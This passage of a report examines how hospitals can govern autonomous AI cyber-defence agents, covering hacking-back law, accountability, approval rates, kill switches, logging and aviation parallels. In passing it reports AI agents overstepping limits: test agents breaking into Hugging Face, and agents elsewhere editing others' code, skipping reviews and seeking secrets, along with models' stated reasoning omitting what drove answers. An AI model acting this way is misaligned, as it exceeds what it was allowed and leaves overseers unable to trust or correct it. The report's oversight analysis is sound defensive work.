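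OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, which showed that an agent can enter an outside organisation's systems without anyone telling it to. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* calls this the highest-profile of several incidents in which agents hacked third parties during evaluations. It also says that OpenAI had tried to contain the models and never intended them to attack anyone, which would make a charge of intentional access hard to prove. The lawyers writing on Mondaq nevertheless argue that such events are turning a theoretical danger into a foreseeable legal risk.

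Foreseeability counts for more in a civil claim than in a prosecution. A hospital that had read about Hugging Face would know that agents sometimes exceed their limits, but not that its own agent would enter a particular server. In Britain, recklessness about damage can be enough for an offence under section 3, but the prosecution must still show that the person knew the act was unauthorised. California has limited defendants' ability to blame an AI's autonomy in civil lawsuits.

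### Clean-up under a court order

Governments can lawfully do some of what the hospital cannot. The CFAA does not apply to the lawfully authorised activities of law enforcement and intelligence agencies, according to an old manual by the US Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section. British police and intelligence agencies also need legal authority, often a warrant, to interfere with someone's computer.

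In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed a spying program called PlugX from about 4,258 computers in the United States. French police and the French security company Sekoia had found a way to make the program delete itself. The FBI tested that the deletion command would not disturb the computers' legitimate functions or collect their contents. A federal court in Pennsylvania issued nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. The FBI then notified the owners through their internet providers.

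The owners had not consented beforehand, so the FBI's authority came from the warrants, and a private company would have lacked that authority. A company can still help, as Sekoia did by contributing its knowledge of the malware while the FBI sent the commands to American machines under the warrants. But an operation lasting months would be too slow to help the hospital's analyst at 02:40, who has to contain the attack inside the hospital and keep the evidence that investigators may need later.

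### The argument over letting companies strike back

Some American officials and companies think this division of labour leaves too much capability unused. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the US government promised to "unleash the private sector", according to Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program*. A bill introduced in 2025, the Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act, proposed reviving letters of marque to use against cybercriminals. These licences once let private ships attack a country's enemies.

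The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, which President Trump signed on 12 August 2026, creates a programme for private companies to hack foreign criminal groups. It gives companies no general right to strike back. The government must vet each company, sign a contract with it and approve every operation in writing before it starts. The government can also require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks the contract. The programme's directors cannot approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. A company that finds it has accessed an American's computer must stop and report it at once.

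The case for the programme begins with the scale of cybercrime. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, by two analysts at a Washington think tank, cites estimates that it costs the United States more than $20 billion a year. Large technology companies own much of the infrastructure that criminals use, and some have intelligence capabilities close to a state's. The analysts think these companies could help most against ransomware gangs, high-volume fraud and scam compounds. They support starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets.

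Opponents worry that companies could hit the wrong target or provoke a response. Volz, in *Trump gives green light to US companies to aim hacks at cybercriminals*, reports that former officials fear the policy could cause chaos, and that one former intelligence official is concerned companies might be able to do things the government's own security agencies have no authority to do. Companies' own worries include liability under the CFAA and retaliation against their staff by drug cartels.

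It is also hard to tell criminals from states. The memorandum forbids attacks only on groups that are an institutional part of a foreign government or wholly operate under its direction, and it assumes that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A gang that sometimes works for Russian intelligence could therefore be a permitted target, although the CSIS analysts read the memorandum as forbidding attacks on any group associated with a state. The analysts warn that sorting out such ties can take months, by which time the chance to act may have passed.

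The memorandum does not exclude AI agents, as Just Security notes. The written approval it requires covers a whole operation, and an agent might choose hundreds of steps within it, so the requirement may allow more autonomy than level 2, which it resembles. Just Security's author, who works at a policy institute that studies such agents, wants realistic tests on practice networks, real-time monitoring, a way to shut the agent down, tamper-proof logs and a narrower list of targets.

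Private action is easiest to justify when the operation is slow and investigators have already identified the target. It is hardest to justify for a victim's agent, which would have to identify the attacker within minutes from evidence the attacker may have planted. If the hospital were American, it could pass its information to an approved company, which could then propose an operation to the government, but the hospital's own agent would still have no permission to attack anyone. American approval doesn't override the law of the country where the server is, so a company that damaged a server in Manchester could face questions under the Computer Misuse Act.

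### When a state runs the agent

International law sets further limits if a government runs the agent. An Australian Army research paper, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, treats autonomous software as a tool of the people who use it. A state can lawfully use the tool where the effects stay within its own territory. Effects in another country may violate that country's sovereignty, unlawfully intervene in its affairs or even amount to a use of force, depending on their nature and extent. States still disagree about those thresholds.

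According to the paper, automatic counter-attacks are especially difficult because the software would have to make complex legal and factual judgements. An agent that mistook the dentist's server for a foreign army's could start a dispute between governments.

Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) argue in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* that United Nations norms concentrate on conduct attributable to states and don't address a private operator whose automatic defences disrupt systems abroad. This gap is narrower when a company acts for a government, because a state is generally responsible for what private parties do on its instructions or under its direction or control. The American programme places companies' operations under federal control, which strengthens their protection under the CFAA but also makes the United States more clearly responsible for their mistakes.

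### Which hospital actions belong at level 0

Probing the attacker's server is the only one of the eight actions in the hospital's table that belongs at level 0 for legal reasons. Probing ranges from connecting to a public web page, which is usually lawful, to trying a stolen password, which is not. An agent responding to an attack is a poor judge of which steps are lawful, so the hospital should forbid all such probing and leave any exception to its lawyers and the police.

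The other seven are lawful under the unauthorised-access rules as long as the hospital controls the system or has the owner's consent. The hospital needs to check this for the imaging server, which a supplier helps to maintain, and for medical devices it leases. If a lease lets only the supplier change a scanner's software, patching that scanner is also at level 0 until the supplier agrees in writing. The hospital could still block the scanner's traffic at its own network switch, although this might put a patient at risk.

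To enforce level 0, the hospital should give the agent no tools for scanning or logging in to outside machines, and let it connect only to a short list of addresses it needs. The agent can still record the attacker's address, the times of each connection and a copy of the hidden program, and prepare them for the police.

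## Name who answers for each action and test whether they can intervene

Seven of the eight actions in the hospital's table are lawful on systems the hospital controls, so somebody has to answer for each of them when it goes wrong. Naming someone is easier than making sure that they could have prevented the mistake.

Suppose the hospital has set the imaging server to level 3. At 02:36 the agent notifies the analyst that it will isolate the server in five minutes. She is on the phone to a ward about another alert, and at 02:41 the agent isolates it. The log shows that she received the notice and did not veto the action. Someone who read only the log would probably blame her, but the managers who set the notice at five minutes and staffed the night shift with two analysts had more control over the outcome than she did.

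### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators misread the state of the reactor, made the accident worse and took much of the blame. The hospital's console could have the same defect if it displayed "server restored" as soon as the agent sent the command to reconnect the server.

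Elish worked from case histories, so she cannot say how often this happens. Her argument also doesn't excuse every operator. An analyst who ignores a clear warning despite having time to act on it has done something wrong. The hospital can judge whether an analyst was at fault only if it knows what the analyst could see and how long she had to act.

*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) describes a "control deficit", a widening gap between what cyber agents can do and the means people have to govern them. Naming an overseer does not by itself narrow this gap. The team, at the US Army Cyber Institute, based the finding on weekly expert discussions over three months and did not measure the gap.

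### Who does what for each class of action

The NCSC's May 2026 guidance tells organisations to settle several names before they deploy an agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they should know who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The hospital should answer these questions for each class of action, because the right person to approve blocking a website may know nothing about stroke care. An illustrative allocation might look like this:

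| Class of action | Grants the permission | Watches | Can stop or reverse it at night | Reports afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a known malicious domain | Head of security | Night analyst | Either night analyst | Head of security, in a monthly summary |
| Disable one admissions clerk's account at night | Head of security and admissions manager | Night analyst | Either night analyst | Head of security, to the admissions manager next morning |
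| Isolate the imaging server | Medical director and head of IT | Night analyst and duty radiographer | Either night analyst, at the radiographer's request if need be | An investigator outside the security team, to the board |

The medical director has to share the decision about the imaging server because she understands what a delayed scan does to a patient. But she will be asleep at 02:41, so the person who stops the agent has to be someone on shift who has a working login and permission to act without ringing a manager.

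The radiographer is in the table because she will probably notice a wrongful isolation before anyone in the security team. In the earlier example she lost time by assuming a routine fault. A notice on her screen with the analyst's direct number would have saved most of that time.

The person who granted the permission should not write the report on a serious mistake. The head of IT might have set the level of autonomy too high, but would be tempted to conclude that the analyst was slow.

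*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* also matches people's roles to the agent's level of autonomy. This helps the hospital decide what the analyst should do at each level, but it still has to give her the authority to do it.

If a managed security provider runs the agent, two people can easily end up watching it with neither able to act. Suppose the provider's analyst notices at 02:43 that the agent has wrongly disconnected a hospital server. Her contract lets her reconnect it only after the hospital opens a ticket. The hospital's on-call manager wants the server back but has no login for the provider's console.

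The contract should therefore let the provider reverse any of its agent's actions without waiting for a ticket. It should also give the hospital its own way to stop the agent, which must work even when the provider doesn't answer the phone. The hospital will need this most when a faulty rule hits all 200 of the provider's customers at once and they all call the same few analysts. The hospital should keep the power to grant permissions, because the provider cannot know which wards depend on which server.

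### Duties on boards and overseers

In the European Union, the NIS2 directive (2022) requires the management bodies of organisations in important sectors, including health care, to approve their organisation's cybersecurity measures, oversee how it carries them out, and take training. Member states must make it possible to hold these bodies liable if the organisation breaks the rules on those measures. If an essential organisation ignores an order to fix a problem, the authorities can seek to have its chief executive temporarily banned from acting as a manager. The directive leaves national rules on the liability of public institutions and officials in place, so the liability of a public hospital's board may differ.

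NIS2 has no specific rules for defence agents, but a board that must oversee security measures would find it hard to explain why it had never asked what the agent may do on its own. The duty to report could also apply to the agent's own mistakes, because the directive defines an incident by its effect on data or services, even if there was no attack. If the agent wrongly isolates a system and disrupts care severely enough, the hospital has to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within about a month.

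The EU's AI Act (2024) covers oversight in more detail, although most of it probably won't apply to a defence agent. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, override them and stop them in a safe state. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

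Lawmakers postponed these duties in July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as safety components of critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Recital 55, in the Act's preamble, says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. Recitals guide how courts interpret a law but are not binding. The exemption also may not cover an agent that is used for something else as well. For example, if the hospital used the agent's records to rate employees' conduct, that use could itself be high-risk.

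A hospital could still use the wording of Article 26 as a checklist. In the example at the start of this section, the analyst had the competence and authority to veto the isolation but lacked support because nobody was free to take the other call.

The British equivalent, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, is not yet law. The government introduced it in November 2025. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill would require regulated organisations to report a qualifying incident within 24 hours and follow up within 72. As introduced, it had no rule on management bodies like the one in NIS2.

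Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* explains that the bill would also bring some medium and large managed service providers under the Information Commissioner's regulation. A provider would have to tell customers that an incident had probably harmed them, but only after filing its full report, which could be three days after its agent disconnected the imaging server. The hospital's contract should require a phone call within minutes.

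On 19 October the government proposed an amendment meant to help it learn how AI-related incidents occur, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation and a consultation will follow. In *Cyber security*, an opinion article for the radio station LBC, Miller says the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. He objects that "you can't lose oversight you never had". When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

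Miller also points out that reporting near misses remains voluntary under the bill. The government said in October that it would look at how to identify and report them, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). The hospital need not wait for this before investigating its own near misses. If the analyst vetoes a wrongful isolation with ten seconds to spare, the hospital should investigate as it would if the server had gone offline.

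Directors of British listed companies must also declare whether their material controls are effective. According to HSF Kramer, the regulator has confirmed that this declaration doesn't require them to guarantee cyber security. A public hospital doesn't have to make the declaration, but its provider might.

### The case against SolarWinds's security chief

In October 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the software company SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in the best-known attempt to hold a security chief personally liable. Russian hackers had planted malicious code in the company's Orion software, and as many as 18,000 customers installed the compromised version. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds and Brown had misled investors about the company's weak security before and after the attack.

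In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He rejected the theory that a law on internal accounting controls covers a company's cybersecurity, and he found that the claims about the company's statements after the attack relied on hindsight. But he let fraud claims proceed against both the company and Brown over a security statement on the company's website. The SEC alleged that the statement described strong passwords and access controls while people inside the company knew that both were poor.

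The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, and the terms prevent it from bringing the same claims again. No court found that Brown had done anything wrong. He was still a defendant for two years, and the 2024 ruling shows that an American judge was willing to let a security chief face trial over what he told the public.

The surviving claims concerned statements about security, not a bad decision during an attack. A listed American hospital company might face a similar risk if it told investors that a person reviews every major action its agent takes, when its managers knew that the analysts approved hundreds of requests a night without reading them.

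In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and hiding a crime after he concealed a data breach. He received three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Neither case suggests that a security chief is likely to be personally liable for an honest mistake about how much autonomy to give an agent, at least under these American laws.

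### How carefully people check an agent's requests

Level 2 protects the hospital only if the analyst refuses the requests she should refuse, and experiments in medicine show how hard this can be. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

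Advice can still improve decisions overall. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2014), in *Automation bias*, gave 26 British family doctors 20 invented prescribing cases and recorded their answers before and after they saw computer advice, some of it wrong. Correct answers rose from about 50% to 58%, but in about 5% of cases the advice led a doctor to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

Neither experiment involved security analysts, who may have more ways to check a recommendation but also have more recommendations to review. The *Unified Framework* cites a global study in which security teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. Reviewing all 4,484 at one minute each would take one person nearly 75 hours.

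The largest recent figures on how often people approve agents' requests come from programming. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approve 93% of its permission requests. This figure doesn't measure how many of the wrong requests they refuse. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, five of them wrong, and a person refuses seven. She may have refused all five wrong ones or none.

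Anthropic responded by letting a second AI model approve most actions in place of the user. In the company's tests, this checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. The hospital could add a similar checker ahead of the analyst, though an attacker who fools the agent with a false log entry might fool the checker too.

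People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble. This is sensible for a programmer's agent, whose mistakes are often easy to undo, but by the time an analyst sees trouble on the imaging server, patients may already be waiting for scans.

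Some evidence also supports human review. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* describes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on incidents involving agents. According to the report, human vigilance matters more than technical barriers when the agents are more capable. This can be true even if most approvals are careless, because investigating odd behaviour is a different job from clearing a queue of requests.

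Many organisations want a human check but have not set one up. Andrew Bolster of Black Duck told Professional Security that in his firm's research 84% of teams wanted a person to check an AI agent's output before it reached live systems, but only 30% had a formally governed process for AI coding tools. Black Duck sells security products, and the two figures measure slightly different things, since the first concerns agents and the second concerns coding tools.

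The hospital can measure how often its analysts catch wrong requests by planting some among the real ones. If the analysts refuse 12 of 20 planted requests, the catch rate in the threshold rule is about 0.6, though 20 requests are too few for a precise estimate. The planted requests must look like plausible mistakes, such as isolating a server during a supplier's maintenance job, because any analyst who is paying attention would refuse an obvious one, such as disconnecting every computer in the hospital.

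Fewer requests should help too. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that confining its programming agent to a restricted area cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. If the hospital approves harmless actions in advance, the analyst will have more time to review the few that could hurt someone.

### Time the whole intervention

To oversee an action that the agent takes alone, a person has to notice it, understand that it is wrong, and override it before it does serious harm. In symbols, the hospital needs

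t(notice) + t(understand) + t(override) < t(harm).

The first three times come from rehearsals. Clinicians or other users of the system have to estimate the last one. Illustrative figures for the hospital might be:

| Wrongful action | Notice | Understand | Override | Total | Serious harm begins after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office laptop | 30 min | 5 min | 1 min | 36 min | Several hours |
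| Isolate the imaging server, telling nobody | 20 min | 4 min | 2 min | 26 min | 10 min |
| Isolate the imaging server and ring the analyst at once | 1 min | 5 min | 2 min | 8 min | 10 min |
| Cut a bedside monitor off from the nurses' station | 1 min | 3 min | 1 min | 5 min | 1 min |

The phone call makes more difference than speeding up any of the analyst's work would, but it doesn't help with the bedside monitor. Calling the analyst the overseer in that case would only give the hospital someone to blame, because nobody could intervene in time.

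The same figures show that a five-minute veto period is too short for the imaging server. If the agent rings the analyst when the period starts, she needs six minutes to notice the call and understand the problem. By then, the server has been offline for a minute. She can have it back online two minutes later, which limits the harm, but she couldn't have vetoed the action in time. The hospital could lengthen the veto period to ten minutes if it accepted the extra delay during real attacks.

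The analyst's average response time doesn't show how often she would be too late. If she averages eight minutes but takes more than ten in three rehearsals out of ten, she would be too late about 30% of the time. Small samples also leave room for error. Even if she succeeds in all 20 rehearsals, her true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

The rehearsals should come unannounced, at night, while the analysts are handling other alerts. Some should include a correct action by the agent, or staff will learn to veto everything that looks like a drill. The hospital can send the notices from a copy of the console so the real imaging server stays online. If a provider runs the agent, the provider's staff should take part too, since the slowest step may be the call between the provider and the hospital.

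If the analysts fail the test, the hospital can lengthen the notice, choose a milder action, add staff or lower the autonomy level. Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* reports that, under the NCSC's May guidance, an organisation should not deploy an agent if it cannot understand, monitor or contain the agent's actions. If the hospital goes ahead anyway, its records should name the managers who set the autonomy level as answerable for the action, because they made the last decision that anyone could have changed.

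### How to stop the agent at once

The NCSC published further advice in a blog post on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. The advice is interim and formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent, and should run it in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that controls which files and networks it can reach. They should also make it easy for outsiders to identify whose agent is contacting them, so that if the hospital's agent floods a supplier's server with requests, the supplier knows whom to call.

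Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx told Professional Security that someone must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting", including at two in the morning. His company has a commercial interest in this view because it builds agents with such controls, but the hospital's night shift illustrates why he is right.

Stopping an agent takes more than closing its window on the console. Commands it has already sent may be waiting for laptops that are switched off, and would isolate them when staff turn them on in the morning. The analyst may need to do several things in order:

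1. Cancel every command that is still waiting.
2. Disable the agent's accounts and end its open sessions.
3. Block its network connections, but leave its computer running to preserve evidence.
4. Work through the list of recent actions and reverse the harmful ones.

One button could carry out the first three, and it must work even during a severe incident. In an earlier example, the agent took down both of the hospital's login servers. If the analyst needs those servers to reach the button, she cannot stop the agent. The button should use a separate account and network connection, and its instructions should be printed.

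Stopping the agent during a real attack removes a defence, so the hospital's scripted rules, such as isolating an office computer with a known virus, should keep running without it. The hospital should also promise not to punish an analyst who stops the agent in good faith but turns out to be wrong. Otherwise she may hesitate during the few minutes when stopping it would help.

### Logs that show what happened

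CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that, under the August advice, organisations should also log, audit and monitor what agents do and make each action attributable to a particular system or user. An agent therefore needs its own account. If it used an engineer's account to isolate a server, the log would show that the engineer had done it.

To reconstruct the isolation of the imaging server, an investigator would need:

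- the alert and the raw data the agent read, including any text written by outsiders
- the exact version of the model, its instructions and its settings
- the rule that permitted the action, and who had approved it
- each command the agent sent, and what the server then did
- when the analyst's notice arrived, when she opened it and what else was on her screen
- who reversed the action, and when service returned to normal

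Recording only the analyst's behaviour would be unfair, so the log should also show when the hospital last tested the notice period and who accepted the result.

The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence than the rest. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints about the answer into questions for two AI models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, but the hospital should still treat an agent's stated reasons as a lead to check against the data the agent received.

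The records must cover the whole task. Miller writes that his company, HelmGuard, found its agents changing colleagues' code, skipping required reviews and, once, trying to fetch secrets from live systems. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, so someone who checked only the first few steps would have missed them. This is a company's account of its own systems, and Miller gives no figures for how often they happened.

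The agent must not be able to edit or delete its logs, so the hospital should send copies to a system that the agent cannot reach. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. Six months would be too short in the stroke patient's case, because she usually has three years to bring a claim in England. The hospital should therefore keep the full record of serious actions for longer, but delete routine material sooner because logs may contain patients' details.

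A hospital can test its logs with little effort. Once a month, someone who was not on duty could pick one of the agent's actions and try to work out from the records alone why the agent took it, who could have stopped it and how long they had to do so.

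## Compare aviation: when an aircraft may override or replace the pilot

An analyst with five minutes to veto an isolation is in much the same position as a pilot whose aircraft has begun to act by itself. Aviation engineers have studied the pilot's position for decades, and after each accident investigators publish what went wrong.

Three protective systems divide authority between the pilot and the machine differently. TCAS, which prevents collisions between airliners, gives the pilots instructions but does not fly the aircraft. Auto GCAS takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. MCAS, on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the nose down without the pilots' approval and played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people.

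### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon a collision could occur. It first announces "traffic" so the crew can look for the other aircraft. If the two aircraft keep converging, it issues a resolution advisory, usually an instruction to climb or descend, and the pilots should respond within about five seconds. The units on the two aircraft coordinate, so if one crew is told to climb, the other is told to descend.

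On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at the same height over southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller, working alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later their TCAS issued an advisory to climb, and the 757's TCAS issued one to descend. The controller's screen showed neither advisory. He repeated his instruction 14 seconds after first giving it, and this time the Tupolev's crew acknowledged it, according to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008). Both aircraft descended and collided near Überlingen. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by BFU, the German accident investigator.

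Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* reports that the investigators blamed both the controller and the Tupolev's pilots. But according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, they criticised Skyguide, the controller's employer, more widely than anyone else, and Skyguide accepted that it had not been running its training and safety management properly.

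The pilots also had no clear rule to follow. According to Albright's *Case study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (2012), American regulations already required crews to obey TCAS over a controller, but those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) did not specify which to obey. MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an article on an aviation company's blog, adds that the TCAS pilot's guide described the system as a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a pilot could reasonably take to mean that the controller had priority.

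The same gap had appeared 17 months earlier, in January 2001, when a trainee controller in Japan contradicted TCAS and two airliners carrying 677 people almost collided. Japan's report on the incident, published eleven days after the Überlingen collision, asked ICAO to give TCAS priority. ICAO changed its rules in November 2003. Pilots now follow a resolution advisory even if a controller says otherwise, and once they report one, the controller stops giving them instructions that affect their height or course.

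TCAS got priority because it has already coordinated with the other aircraft. A controller who doesn't know what the other crew has been told can give an order that seems sensible but causes a collision. The hospital could lose both its login servers in a similar way if the agent isolated one and the on-call manager, unaware of this, told a technician to shut down the other.

For each class of action, the hospital has to decide whether the agent or a person takes priority when they conflict, tell everyone on shift, and show the person giving the order what the agent has already done. It doesn't have to follow ICAO in giving priority to the machine. For the imaging server, it might prefer the person who can telephone the wards.

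### Auto GCAS waits until the last useful moment

According to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), crashing an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of F-16 losses but 75% of F-16 pilots' deaths. For a few seconds, a pilot may lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented, or concentrate so closely on a target that he loses track of his altitude. The US Air Force, NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to take over at such moments.

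Its designers gave it three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

Preventing collisions, the system's purpose, comes last because a recovery that broke the wings would be worse than no system at all, and a system that pulled up during an intended low pass would soon annoy pilots into switching it off. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighters, says Auto GCAS should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision.

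The system meets the second requirement by acting late. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It takes over only when the set margin between that path and the ground is about to disappear, then flies the manoeuvre and returns control. The pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog, but doesn't need to do anything for it to work.

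Waiting also makes false alarms rare, because by that moment a pilot who knew where the ground was would almost always have pulled up. In the threshold for acting at once, p is therefore close to 1, C is small because the manoeuvre is short, and D is the pilot's life. Few actions in the hospital's table come close to that combination.

Test pilots flew at the ground and at mountainsides to see whether the system would save them, and flew low over rough terrain to see whether it would interfere when it shouldn't. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force's 416th Flight Test Squadron tested the system before installation across the F-16 fleet began in 2013, and has continued to test fixes for problems found in service.

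The highest published count of saves comes from Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, which credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents, as some of the aircraft had two seats. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, and claims that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Neither count is dated, so the difference may be one recent save. Both organisations helped build the system, but these saves are easier to believe than most safety claims. In one case, the pilot was unconscious when the aircraft rolled upright. Neither organisation gives the number of unwanted activations alongside its count.

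The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also sponsored work on civil use, including Hook, Urban and colleagues' evaluation of a ground-collision avoidance system (2024) and a certification roadmap for small aircraft, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki's *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification Roadmap* (2024). A small propeller aircraft can't pull up as sharply as a fighter, so the system has to start the pull-up earlier, when it is more likely that the pilot is flying low on purpose. Slow actions in cyber defence have the same drawback. If the pharmacy server takes ten minutes to shut down without corrupting its orders, the agent must decide ten minutes sooner, with less evidence.

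### Four classes of failure and one in a billion

Aviation regulators ask how bad a failure would be before they ask how likely it is. The answer determines how rare the failure has to be. The main classes for airliners, with the usual European figures, are:

| Class | What the failure does | Highest allowed probability per flight hour | For one system running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly reduces safety margins or adds a little work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | Once in six weeks |
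| Major | Significantly reduces safety margins or adds much more work, and may injure people | 1 in 100,000 | Once in 11 years |
| Hazardous | Seriously injures or kills a few people, or overloads the crew so that they may not cope | 1 in 10 million | Once in 1,100 years |
| Catastrophic | Kills many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | Once in 114,000 years |

Regulators derived the last figure from the record of older airliners, which had a serious accident about once in a million flight hours. Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. To keep new designs at least as safe, regulators allowed one such accident in ten million hours from all systems together. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they allowed each one once in a billion hours.

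No test programme could show this directly, since 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 114 years to log a billion hours. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often the dangerous combinations should occur. If each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, provided the failures are independent. In November 2014, however, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in similar positions over Spain. These sensors measure the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The flight computers used the readings from the two that agreed and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew recovered.

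Airliner rules therefore also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. They treat software differently from parts that wear out. Nobody can measure how often a design error in software will cause a failure, so regulators demand more rigorous specification, review and testing as the possible harm increases. The most rigorous development level, A, is for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure.

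### MCAS acted on one sensor

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

In the first design, MCAS could move the tail by 0.6 degrees, and only when acceleration and angle of attack were both high. During development, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees based on the angle-of-attack reading alone. It could also act again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

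Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as a major failure. A single sensor can be reliable enough for a system whose failure is classified as major, but not for one whose failure is classified as catastrophic. The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the movement within seconds, correct it with switches on the control column and, if it continued, cut power to the motor that moves the tail.

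The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this assumption in September 2019. It found that Boeing had moved the tail in its simulator tests but had not simulated a faulty sensor, which would also have set off a stall warning and alerts that the speed and height readings disagreed. A congressional investigation later found that in a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic.

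On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, a miscalibrated sensor made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots' manual didn't explain the system, and the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. By the time of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, Boeing had told pilots they could cut power to the motor that MCAS used to move the tail's stabiliser. The crew did so, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser with the hand wheel. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. An override that works in rehearsal may be unusable once an emergency has developed.

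### Who paid for MCAS

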